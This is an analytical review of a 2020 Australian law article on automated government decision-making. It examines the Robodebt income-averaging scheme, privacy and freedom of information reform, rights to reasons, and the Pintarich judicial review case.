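# "Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era": Ng, O'Sullivan, Paterson and Witzleb on automated government decisions

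## The article, its question and the background

In *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, a 2020 article in the UNSW Law Journal, Yee-Fui Ng, Maria O'Sullivan, Moira Paterson and Normann Witzleb ask whether Australian public law is "fit for purpose" now that software does part of officials' work, and what should change if it is not. Public law governs how the state uses its powers over people. It took its present Australian form in the 1970s and 1980s, when officials working from files decided pension claims and tax bills. By 2003, a wide range of federal agencies were using automated decision-making, in which a computer system makes all or part of a government decision. These agencies included the tax office and the departments of defence and veterans' affairs.

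Ng, O'Sullivan, Paterson and Witzleb all taught law at Monash University in Victoria when they wrote the article, and all belonged to the university's Castan Centre for Human Rights Law. They argue that Australians can largely rely on existing institutions, such as tribunals, ombudsmen and parliamentary committees, to challenge many government decisions. But they say the statutes on privacy, freedom of information and judicial review (in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful) have not kept up with technology, and that Parliament should amend them.

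Two further questions underlie the article. The first is whether the law can correct faults in a whole system and protect groups, as well as help the individual who complains. The second is how much Australia can borrow from countries with different administrative law.

### Three stages, judged together

Ng and colleagues follow an automated decision from start to finish. An agency first collects personal data or obtains it from another agency, and privacy law limits what it may do. The person affected then needs to find out what happened and why, which freedom of information law and the right to written reasons are meant to allow. Finally, that person may ask a court to set the decision aside through judicial review.

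Ng, O'Sullivan, Paterson and Witzleb insist on looking at the three stages together because weakness at one stage undermines the next. Someone who cannot learn how a computer reached a figure has little to put before a judge, and a judge who sees only the final figure may never learn that the data behind it were bad. Their other reason is that automation in tax, social security and veterans' entitlements covers the entire system, so a single design fault can harm a very large number of people at once, most of whom will never sue.

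The authors acknowledge that they leave aside the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which at that time offered merits review, meaning it could reconsider a decision and replace it with a better one. They use judicial review as their illustration instead. That is a reasonable way to keep the article to a manageable length, but it fits poorly with their conclusion, because their confidence in existing institutions rests heavily on the bodies they did not examine.

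### The Australian setting

In 1971 the Kerr Committee called for modern administrative institutions that could combine efficient government with justice for the individual citizen. Parliament responded with a series of statutes that lawyers still call the "new administrative law". It created the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 1975 and the Ombudsman in 1976. The Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, or ADJR Act, gave people a simpler route to the Federal Court. The Freedom of Information Act followed in 1982 and the Privacy Act in 1988. Justice Brennan wrote in 1977 that the reforms would help citizens by making officials write down reasons they had previously kept to themselves, which a person could then use to mount an effective challenge.

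As Hogan-Doran observed in *Computer says no* (2017), the drafters envisaged a government of human policy makers and bureaucrats, not algorithms. Much of the legal difficulty that Ng and colleagues describe comes from words such as "decision" and "reasons", which nobody in the 1970s needed to define with machines in mind.

Australia also has no federal charter of human rights, and it belongs to no regional system like the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2020, Dutch campaigners persuaded a court to strike down SyRI, a system for flagging people as welfare-fraud risks, for breaching the right to privacy. A welfare recipient in Sydney cannot challenge an automated system in federal court on that ground, and has to show instead that officials went beyond their powers under a statute or broke a rule of administrative law. As the authors describe it, Australian public law provides protections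 that constitutional rights provide elsewhere, but with fewer legal tools.

### The yardstick

Ng, O'Sullivan, Paterson and Witzleb need a standard outside the statutes to judge whether the law is good enough. They use what judges and scholars call the values of public law. Robert French, a former Chief Justice of the High Court, listed lawfulness, rationality and fairness, together with accessible procedures, intelligible explanations and accountability. The Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, drew on French's work in a 2004 report on automated decisions and settled on lawfulness, fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. James Allsop, then Chief Justice of the Federal Court, added equality and individual dignity, and warned against treating these values as separate items on a list.

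In their conclusion the authors narrow these values to lawfulness, rationality, fairness and transparency. For a debt notice produced by a computer, lawfulness depends on whether the statute allowed the agency to raise the debt, and rationality on whether the evidence could support the figure. Fairness requires that the person had a real chance to answer, and transparency that they could find out how the agency reached its result. The authors leave out efficiency, but argue that respecting the other values will not unduly obstruct it. In *Combatting the Code*, a later book on the same subject, Ng (2025) again includes efficiency among the values for assessing government automation.

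The authors describe reasoning from these values to reforms as working from the "bottom up". Working from the "top down" means looking at international principles and foreign law, chiefly European, and asking what Australia could adapt. The two methods complement each other. Hardly anyone opposes transparency, but supporting it does not settle whether an agency must release its source code, or to whom. Foreign statutes give detailed answers to such questions, but they come from legal systems with enforceable rights, and the authors concede that Australia would have to find its own way to a similar effect.

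### Kinds of automation and the "golden rule"

In a rules-based automated system, programmers write the criteria and the computer applies them rigidly. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate committee report, gives an example from the Ombudsman's guide, a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Machine learning software instead finds patterns in data, and its results can be hard to explain even for the people who built it.

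Systems also differ in how much they leave to people. Under partial automation, a computer might match records or suggest an outcome, but an officer decides. Under full automation, nobody reviews the case before the result goes out. Ng and colleagues credit automation with speed and consistency when agencies make many decisions, and they do not treat it as bad in itself. They think the risk depends on how much discretion a decision requires and how seriously it affects the person. The Allens Hub (2023), a research centre at UNSW, made a similar argument in a submission on Robodebt, saying that automated systems best suit prescriptive rules and that a human should make the final decision in some cases.

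The Department of Home Affairs and the Department of Veterans' Affairs reported that they followed a "golden rule", under which a computer may grant an application but only a person may refuse one. In 2020 Home Affairs stated that a machine never makes an adverse visa decision. The rule is attractive because a mistaken approval rarely hurts the applicant, and officers can spend their time on the doubtful cases.

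The golden rule works for visas because the outcome is yes or no, and the applicant clearly wants a yes. Ng and colleagues point out that it is harder to apply when the decision is an amount. If a computer sets someone's benefit at A$400 a fortnight, the decision is favourable compared with no benefit but adverse if the correct amount is A$450, and the computer cannot classify it without already having the correct amount. A demand for repayment is always adverse, so a department that took the rule seriously would have involved a person in every one.

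### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt was a Department of Human Services scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The department was then responsible for the welfare agency Centrelink. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015. Centrelink officers had previously selected about 7 per cent of income discrepancies for manual review, but from July 2016, according to Ng and colleagues, the system sent letters automatically. In *The Robodebt Scandal*, Colquhoun (2023) quotes a ministerial press release that boasted of 20,000 "compliance interventions" a week, up from 20,000 a year.

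The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which reports on an investigation into six people involved in the scheme, describes the calculation. The tax office supplied a person's wages for the year. The system divided them evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had told the department at the time. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove they had not under-reported. Anyone who did not received a demand for repayment.

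In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Her wages for the year total A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The system attributes that average to every fortnight in which she reported nothing, so it wrongly records A$13,000 of undeclared income. It also understates her earnings in the first half of the year by the same sum, but this does not offset the error because she drew no benefits then. Her debt would be less than A$13,000, since the department would claim only the part of her benefits that she would have lost with that income. The department might add a 10 per cent penalty.

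If the woman's employer had told the tax office exactly when she worked, and the department had averaged her income over only those 13 fortnights, the calculation would have been correct. The department often did use the employer's dates, but these might not match the period actually worked, and averaging over any period hides changes in income within it. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady income was the exception for casual workers and for students whose academic year straddles two tax years.

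Before Robodebt, officials seldom averaged incomes, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). When they did, it was usually with the recipient's agreement, and alongside other evidence that earnings had been regular. Robodebt treated averages as proof of debt, although entitlement under the Social Security Act depended on income in each fortnight. Recipients had to disprove the debts, and some had to reconstruct their earnings from five years earlier. AUSPUBLAW's *Administrative law and Centrelink's "robodebt" system* (2017) noted that the system could also count the same wages twice when a person had reported an employer's business name and the tax office held a different one.

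The harm fell on people with little money to spare, and Ng and colleagues point to its disproportionate effect on Indigenous people, older people and people with disabilities. The Royal Commission into the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in it, and was confident that these were not the only such deaths. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion, according to excerpts from the Commission's report compiled by the lobby group Self Employed Australia (*Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

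### Was it machine learning?

Ng and colleagues mistakenly describe Robodebt as "an online machine learning method" for raising and recovering debts. Earlier in the article, they define machine learning as a computer performing a task without explicit instructions, but Robodebt followed an explicit instruction to divide a year's wages by the number of fortnights.

The Royal Commission reached the same view of the technology three years later. *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, published by iTnews, quotes the Commission's description of "a system of business rules" that was "extremely rigid" and would stay in place until a person changed it. Colquhoun reports that the government had hoped to use artificial intelligence and consulted Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency, which warned that the data might not be good enough. The department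 then used coded rules instead.

The slip does little damage to the article's legal analysis of Robodebt, which deals with income averaging and describes it correctly. It matters more for the choice of remedy. Someone who believes that a self-taught algorithm produced the false debts will turn to explainable AI and records of training data, but neither would have helped with Robodebt, whose central rule was simple enough to apply by hand. University of Melbourne researchers concluded in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) that, because the algorithm was so simple, its harms were entirely predictable from the outset.

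Some people predicted these problems. The department's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the figure staff calculated by hand. In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. The people who received the letters knew none of this, and most did not know their debts had been calculated by averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while the proposal was on its way to Cabinet in 2015, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

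## Privacy, reasons for decisions and freedom of information

### Privacy rules in 2020

When Ng, O'Sullivan, Paterson and Witzleb wrote, the federal Privacy Act had no rule specific to automated decisions. An agency that automated its decisions followed the same general principles as one that kept paper files. It had to publish a privacy policy, collect personal information only for permitted purposes, control how it stored and disclosed that information, and take reasonable steps to ensure that the information it used was accurate. Someone with a false Robodebt debt might have complained under the accuracy principle, but no privacy rule required the department to explain how it had calculated the debt.

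Ng and colleagues wanted Parliament to add specific protections. They also criticised the courts' narrow reading of "personal information", because the principles protect only information that fits the term. The Act defined it as information "about" an identifiable individual. *Privacy Commissioner v Telstra Corporation* (2017) arose after a journalist asked the telephone company Telstra for the metadata it held on his mobile service. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal found that some of the network data was about the service Telstra provided, not about him. The Full Federal Court dismissed the Commissioner's appeal. It held that "about an individual" was a separate requirement, and that data did not meet it merely because someone could trace the data to a person.

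Ng and colleagues think this underestimates what technical data can reveal about a person. Suppose a welfare agency used the times and places of a claimant's log-ins to infer that the claimant lived with a partner. The claimant could lose a payment because of these records, even though each one on its own looks like a fact about a network.

"Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era" turns to Europe for specific protections. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision is authorised by a law that also lays down suitable safeguards. Convention 108+, the Council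 of Europe's updated data protection treaty, had not yet come into force in 2020. Its article 9 would give people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them unless someone takes their views into account.

Neither provision bans automated government decisions. A parliament can pass a statute that lets computers decide benefit claims, and the practical value of article 22 then depends on the safeguards in that statute. The word "solely" also leaves room for dispute about systems in which an official approves whatever the computer proposes. Ng and colleagues do not draft an Australian version, so their privacy proposal is less definite than their proposals on reasons and freedom of information.

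The paper also considered data sharing between agencies, on which Robodebt depended. The government was then preparing a general data-sharing law and had promised that agencies could not use it for compliance or law enforcement. Parliament passed the law as the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022. The promise covered only sharing under that Act, so it did not protect against an agency matching welfare and tax records under another statute.

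### The disclosure duty of December 2026

In 2023, iTnews' *Gov to make automated decision-making transparent* reported that the government had responded to a review of the Privacy Act by promising specific legislation on automated decisions. The government agreed to 38 of the review's 116 proposals, including a right to ask for meaningful information about how such decisions are made.

Parliament enacted something weaker, a duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 received Royal Assent on 10 December 2024, and the duty starts on 10 December 2026. It binds agencies as well as companies, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making*. It covers decisions made after that date even if they use data collected earlier, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under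 the Privacy Act*.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, or OAIC, regulates both privacy and freedom of information. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) sets out three conditions for the duty:

- The agency or company has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
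- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that individual.

The definition of a program is broad enough to include fixed rules as well as machine learning, and the OAIC gives a spreadsheet as an example. The duty covers a formula that ranks callers to a domestic violence hotline if the ranking is a key factor in whom staff answer first, but not one that only calculates a caller's age from a date of birth. It also covers favourable decisions, so a department that follows the "golden rule" must still disclose its automated approvals.

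The agency has to publish only general information. Its privacy policy must state the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they substantially help people make. Robodebt would have met all three conditions. The department could have complied by stating that it used income records from the tax office to identify and raise welfare debts. It would not have had to mention averaging, so reading the policy would not have helped a recipient see the mistake.

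The federal duty does not give people a right to request information about a decision or to contest it, and the agency need not notify the person affected. It also excludes commercially confidential information about the system. The OAIC calls the duty less onerous than Western Australia's, which began on 1 July 2026. Agencies there must notify people of significant automated decisions, tell them on request how the system works, and let them ask for human intervention. The OAIC released guidance on the federal duty on 30 September 2026 (*New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026).

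### The draft law of August 2026

On 31 August 2026 the government released the Attorney-General's Department's draft *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* for comment. None of its six schedules deals with automated decisions. The main measures, as the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, described them in *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), include a fair and reasonable test for handling data, a right to have large digital platforms erase it, and stricter rules on consent. The 2024 Act dealt with 23 of the review's proposals, by the count in Johnson Winter Slattery's *Second tranche of Australian Privacy Act reform*, but this second round still omits the right to meaningful information.

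The draft does address the authors' complaint about the Telstra case, because it would define personal information as information that "relates to" an identifiable individual, instead of information "about" one. A note adds that a person can be identifiable without a name, for example through location data or patterns of activity. The draft also treats information that an agency derives from other data as information it has collected, so the privacy principles would cover a computer-generated risk score for a welfare recipient as soon as the agency recorded it.

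The fair and reasonable test would protect people dealing with government less than it would protect customers of a business. It would not apply where an Australian law requires or authorises the collection, use or disclosure of personal information. Agencies usually act under statutes, so many of their data-matching programs could fall within that exception.

### The right to reasons and the Schouten case

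A person who cannot get an explanation through privacy law may ask for reasons for the decision. Australian common law gives no general right to reasons, as the High Court held in *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* in 1986. The right comes from statute, and officials usually have to give reasons only when someone asks. Under the ADJR Act, the official must set out the findings on material questions of fact, refer to the evidence for them, and give the reasons for the decision.

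The Administrative Appeals Tribunal Act had a matching provision in section 28. The Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 replaced that Act, and the right to request reasons is now in section 268. As the OAIC notes, the new Act copies the old definition of a "decision", which is very wide and includes doing or refusing to do "any other act or thing".

Courts expect officials to explain in a statement of reasons how they reasoned from the evidence to the result, not just to list the evidence and state the result. In *Campbelltown City Council v Vegan* (2006), Justice Basten added that where more than one conclusion was open, the decision-maker also had to explain why they preferred one to another. All these rules assume that a person did the reasoning.

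"Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era" uses *Re Schouten* (2011) to show how automation can make a decision hard to explain. The applicant challenged the rate of a youth allowance, which depended on a test of the family's "actual means". At the hearing, the department's representative could not explain how the system had calculated the rate. The database and its programming had become so complex that the department could no longer replicate the calculation. The tribunal eventually established that the rate was correct. Senior Member Britton nonetheless called for greater transparency and said people needed "a plain English explanation" of the basis for a decision, because they cannot challenge a decision they do not understand.

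In *Re Schouten*, the department had calculated the amount correctly, but the applicant had to go through a tribunal hearing to find that out. A short worked calculation with the original notice might have avoided the hearing. The problem arose in 2011, in a system that applied a statutory means test. Ng and colleagues stress how hard machine learning is to explain, but the case suggests that ordinary programs can become just as obscure if an agency keeps no record of each calculation.

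### What the authors would require

Ng and colleagues would amend section 13 of the ADJR Act to require agencies to design AI systems that capture reasons as they work. For machine learning, the agency would document the model's logic and how it was trained and tested. The system would also log a statement of reasons for every prediction or decision at the time it was made. They also support the Administrative Review Council's 2004 recommendation that agencies explain a decision when they notify the person of it, without waiting for a request.

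Ng, O'Sullivan, Paterson and Witzleb also adopt an Australian Human Rights Commission proposal to give everyone affected a non-technical explanation. A technical explanation, detailed enough for an expert to check the system, would be available where necessary or on request. In *Re Schouten*, the non-technical explanation would have shown the applicant which income and assets counted and how they reduced the allowance. The technical explanation would have let an expert rerun the calculation, which the department could not do.

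The Commission also proposed that government should not use a system to make decisions that could infringe human rights if the system cannot produce reasonable explanations. Ng and colleagues broadly support this but point out that, without a federal charter of rights, an agency may be unable to tell which decisions the ban covers. In its 2021 final report, the Commission avoided this problem by recommending more broadly that government should not make any administrative decision for which it cannot generate reasons or a technical explanation.

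### Whether a logged output is a reason

The logging proposal assumes that a computer's records can count as reasons, and they often can when the system applies fixed rules. In an invented example, a log might show that a claimant earned A$600 in a fortnight, that the Social Security Act allowed A$150 before any reduction, and that the program cut the payment by 50 cents for each dollar above that. The log would give the claimant a finding of fact, a rule and a result, any of which they could dispute. A log from Robodebt would have shown the income averaging, and a lawyer could have checked the Act and found no authority for it.

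A machine learning model leaves a different kind of record. Suppose it rates a claimant's risk of overpayment at 0.83, and the agency stops payment above 0.8. The log can preserve the data, the version of the model, the score and the factors that raised it most. But the score measures how closely the claimant resembles people in past cases, while the statute requires a finding that the claimant was overpaid. The score also does not explain why the agency set the limit at 0.8 rather than 0.9, a choice that decided the case. As a statement of reasons, the log would therefore lack both the required finding of fact and the explanation that *Vegan* requires.

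Human reasons are imperfect too, since officials often write them after making up their minds and a court has only the written account to go on. That is a fair argument against demanding a complete description of what happened inside a model, but reasons must still connect the result to the statutory test and to facts about the person. An official who uses a risk score to select a file, then examines the payslips and makes a finding, can give proper reasons without explaining the model, but if nobody examines the file, there is no such finding to report.

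Ng and colleagues suggest that research on explainable AI may help produce reasons "or at least some meaningful equivalent". When machine learning is used without human review, a log may be able to provide only an equivalent. Their proposal would be stronger if it also barred fully automated decisions whose logged grounds do not address the statutory criteria.

### Documents, information and opacity

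Freedom of information law could help people who need to know about a system as a whole. Ng and colleagues describe two ways automated decisions are opaque. People often do not realise that a computer was involved, or they know nothing about the program. Even when they do know, the program may be a "black box", whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose workings few understand.

The Freedom of Information (FOI) Act gives a right of access to documents held by federal agencies. It also requires agencies to publish certain material without waiting for a request, including the operational information they use to make decisions affecting the public. A person could in principle obtain the contract for an automated system, the results of accuracy tests and the data used to train it, but journalists and individuals had great difficulty getting information about Robodebt through FOI requests.

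"Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era" attributes part of the difficulty to the word "documents". An applicant must specify the documents they want, which is hard without knowing how the system works or what records it generates. The Act imposes no general duty to create or keep documents, and the Archives Act determines what an agency must retain. If the agency has deleted its training data, an applicant cannot obtain it.

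The paper proposes extending the right to cover "information", as the United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act 2000 does. This would make requests easier to word, but the gain may be smaller than it looks, because section 17 of the Australian Act already requires an agency, within limits, to produce a written document from data on its computers if its ordinary equipment can do so. The British Act also covers only recorded information, so it does not require an agency to write an explanation that nobody has recorded. The paper separately proposes that archives law should deal specifically with AI records and the retention of training data, which addresses that problem more directly.

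### Trade secrets and vote-counting software

A document that exists may still be exempt. Section 47 of the FOI Act protects trade secrets, as well as other information that could reasonably be expected to lose some or all of its commercial value if disclosed. Even a slight loss can be enough, and the section does not require weighing the public interest in disclosure. The exemption protects the commercial interests of both agencies and private suppliers.

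In *Re Cordover and Australian Electoral Commission* (2015), an applicant sought the source code of software the Commission used to count votes. The Commission had developed the software at substantial cost and licensed it to others. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal held that the code was a trade secret because the Commission had limited its circulation, it had commercial value, and the Commission used it in trade. The tribunal did not have to consider whether voters had an interest in checking how a public body counted their votes.

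*Cordover* would not necessarily protect the code of every government system. A welfare department that wrote a program for its own use and never sold it would find it harder to show that the program had a role in trade. The exemption is more likely to apply when an agency buys software from a company that also sells it elsewhere.

Ng and colleagues propose an exception for information needed to explain algorithms that make decisions affecting individuals. They correctly identify the exemption as section 47 in their analysis, but their recommendation refers to section 43. The slip may have arisen because section 43 contained the exemption for business documents before Parliament reorganised the Act in 2010. Even with an exception to section 47, section 13A of the ADJR Act would still allow officials to omit another party's trade secrets from a statement of reasons, and a supplier could resist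 a detailed technical explanation on that ground.

### The European right to an explanation

Ng, O'Sullivan, Paterson and Witzleb prefer article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR as a model for transparency. It entitles people to know that an automated decision exists, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. They consider this arguably narrower than the Australian right to reasons, but perhaps more workable for AI. They would amend the Privacy Act to include an equivalent right.

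In 2020 it was unclear how much such a right required. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this in February 2025, in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer could understand. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

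For someone with a Robodebt notice, that kind of explanation could have been one sentence saying that the debt would disappear if the department used their actual pay for each fortnight. It would have been more useful to them than the source code.

The Court also held that a company relying on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access because a trade secret is at stake. In *Cordover*, by contrast, the finding that the code was a trade secret was enough to refuse access. The European approach would also suit the paper's proposed exception to section 47, because a tribunal could examine a supplier's code in private and release only what the affected person needed.

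### Where FOI reform stands

"Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era" proposes a third amendment to the FOI Act, which would require agencies to publish a general description of the automated systems they use to make decisions about people. The OAIC considers that the existing publication rules already cover this. In October 2025 it reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that had statutory authority to automate decisions. Only four (17 per cent) disclosed their use of automated decision-making in the material they published under the FOI Act. Other sources suggested that another two were using automation without disclosing it there. The OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 17 used it. Some of them may not, but a member of the public would have no way of knowing.

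The OAIC recommended that these agencies publish the statute that authorises automation, state whether they use automation, and list the decisions involved, with examples that people can understand. It wanted the disclosures to cover every kind of system, from simple calculators to machine learning. In May 2026 it was consulting on changes to its FOI guidelines to make clear that agencies must publish this information. The changes would achieve much of what the third amendment would, without new legislation, though the low rate of disclosure suggests the OAIC will also have to check whether agencies comply.

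The other two amendments require Parliament to act. The FOI bill the government introduced in September 2025 mainly dealt with other matters, such as application fees, anonymous requests and Cabinet documents. In its May 2026 paper, the OAIC still described the FOI right as a right of access to documents.

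## When a court can review an automated decision

Ng and colleagues examine judicial review last. A person who challenges a federal decision usually applies to the Federal Court under the ADJR Act. The applicant has to show that there was a "decision", that it was administrative in character, and that an official made it under an enactment.

The High Court held in *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990) that a decision must generally be "final or operative and determinative" of the issue. A preliminary step is not a decision in this sense unless a statute provides for it, but an error in that step can still be a reason to set aside the final decision. The word "administrative" excludes the making of laws and the rulings of courts, and most of what an agency does by contract or as ordinary office management is not done "under an enactment".

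In a welfare agency, a risk score that sends a file to an investigator would usually be a preliminary step. A notice demanding repayment of A$3,000 would be a decision if an official had considered the case and issued the notice. It is less clear whether the notice is a decision when a computer issues it and no official has looked at the case.

### The tax office's letter to Joseph Pintarich

Ng and colleagues rely mainly on *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a three-judge appeal in the Federal Court of Australia. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office put his debt at A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, spoke to Pintarich in early December and noted that Pintarich would pay the tax itself while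 the office considered the interest.

On 8 December, Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it without Celantano reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept "a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" by 30 January 2015 and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. The sum was only about A$17,000 more than the tax, so the office appeared to have waived nearly all the interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it agreed to waive only part of the interest.

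Pintarich argued that the office had used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and could not use it again to reach a worse result for him. All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant that A$839,115.43 would settle the whole account, but Pintarich lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought this situation "unlikely to arise very often".

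Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether the officer was doing the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. Celantano had the authority to waive the interest, and nothing warned Pintarich of a mistake. Kerr compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, receives back with an error, and signs without checking. Kerr thought an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what the officer had been thinking. Kerr also wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" now that computers decide matters without human thought.

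Kerr's approach would not have bound the tax office to every computer error. The office could have argued that it had made a decision in December 2014 but that the decision was invalid, which sometimes allows an agency to decide again. It chose not to make that argument. *'It is a bad look'*, a critical article in the *E-Journal of Tax Research*, takes its title from a senior tax official's description of the refusal to waive the interest.

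### Does a decision need human deliberation?

Ng and O'Sullivan responded to the judgment in a 2019 article, "Deliberation and Automation: When Is a Decision a 'Decision'?", and the 2020 article builds on it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A decision under the ADJR Act requires a person to deliberate.
2. When a system is fully automated, nobody deliberates about the individual case.
3. The system's output is therefore probably not a decision, and a court cannot review it under the Act.
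4. Agencies gain a "perverse incentive" to automate fully, because they can avoid judicial review by doing so.

*Pintarich* supports the claim about deliberation less strongly than Ng and colleagues suggest. Pintarich had asked the court to review the May 2016 decision, which a person had made, so the court did not need to decide whether a computer's output was reviewable. The majority asked whether the tax office had used its power under the tax statute in 2014. They said that cases on the scope of the ADJR Act gave "only limited, if any, assistance". They took their two-part test from a refugee case about when a tribunal's decision became final, and accepted that the test might not suit every issue.

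The majority also had to address a Western Australian case in which two organisers had asked the Shire of Broome for permits to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The state's Court of Appeal held that by granting one application the shire had also decided to refuse the other, even though nobody had expressly considered a refusal. Moshinsky and Derrington distinguished the case partly because it concerned the meaning of "decision" in review legislation. The ADJR Act is also review legislation, so the polo case may be the better guide to the question Ng and colleagues raise, although it involved a state statute and unusual facts.

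Ng and colleagues also describe the mental element as a "process of deliberation, assessment and/or analysis". Those are the trial judge's words, and the majority's test required only a mental process of reaching a conclusion. The difference could matter when officials approve whatever a computer proposes. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) gives the example of an official who signs off a computer's recommendation without analysing the data. That official has arguably still reached a conclusion.

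Soon after the judgment in *Pintarich*, Huggins asked in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) whether traditional doctrines still suited the digital age. In a fuller analysis, *Addressing Disconnection* (2021), Huggins acknowledged that the majority had confined themselves to the tax statute, but thought they had set a wider precedent by adopting a general description of how people make decisions, and cited a later Federal Court judgment, *Grass v Slattery* (2018), as an example. A trial judge faced with a fully automated decision might therefore follow *Pintarich*. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, but such a refusal sets no precedent, so the court remains free to take Kerr's view in another case, although Ng and colleagues take the refusal to make the majority's view "the final word".

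### From a template letter to full automation

The system in *Pintarich* was only partly automated. An officer, Celantano, chose to send a letter, entered the details and meant to record an arrangement about payment. The dispute arose because the letter did not match what he intended. When a computer handles a case alone, there is no officer whose intentions could differ from the output.

A court could conclude that such an output is even less like a decision, since nobody thought about the case at all. It could also conclude that officials did their thinking when they approved the program and agreed to let its results stand. The second view is fairly convincing for a fixed formula, because anyone who approves the formula settles in advance what happens to each set of facts. It is much less convincing for machine learning, because the officials who approve a model may have no idea how it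 will treat a particular person.

The incentive to automate is also limited, because an agency that denies having made a decision may lose the legal authority it needs to act. A department that told a court nobody had decided to raise a debt could explain why the person owed the money only if the statute created the debt without a decision. Denying a decision is more useful to an agency that wants to withdraw something favourable, as the tax office did. An agency can also collect a great deal of money before anyone sues.

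The government has said that automation should not displace review rights, and the Attorney-General's Department stated in a consultation paper that administrative law applies whether a person or an automated system makes a decision. This policy is reassuring, but the paper does not bind the courts, and in *Pintarich* the tax office's lawyers successfully argued that there had been no decision.

### Deeming provisions

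Parliament has dealt with part of the problem through deeming provisions, which treat a computer's output as the decision of a named official or agency. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, added in 2001, allows the Secretary of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the Secretary's own. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 Acts that authorise automated decisions, though the wording varies.

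Ng and colleagues consider whether these provisions preserve review under the Constitution, but they could also help applicants under the ADJR Act. If Parliament has called an output a decision and attributed it to the Secretary, an applicant has a good argument that it is a decision under an enactment, though the output would still have to be final. The government might reply that the deeming applies only within the Act that contains it. But then a computer program could take away someone's benefit and the person would lose the ordinary means of challenging it. A court would probably want clearer words before accepting that.

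Section 6A was in force throughout Robodebt, so *Pintarich* might not have prevented an ADJR challenge to those debts even if the computer had raised them alone. The gap that worries Ng and colleagues is therefore probably narrower than they suggest. It mainly concerns programs that no deeming provision covers, and communications like the Pintarich letter that misstate what an officer has concluded.

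A deeming provision does not make the output lawful. Under the tax statute in *Pintarich*, an officer had to be "satisfied" of certain matters before waiving interest. If a program had decided whether to waive it, treating the result as the officer's decision would not prove that anyone was satisfied of those matters. Once the court had agreed to hear the case, an applicant could argue that the decision should be set aside for that reason.

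### Section 75(v) and officers of the Commonwealth

An applicant can also seek review under section 75(v) of the Constitution, which does not use the word "decision". It gives the High Court jurisdiction when someone seeks an order requiring an "officer of the Commonwealth" to perform a public duty, stay within a legal power or stop unlawful conduct. The Judiciary Act gives the Federal Court the same jurisdiction. This kind of review is usually harder for the applicant, who generally has to show a jurisdictional error, meaning a mistake serious enough to put the decision outside the official's power. It also lacks the ADJR Act's right to written reasons.

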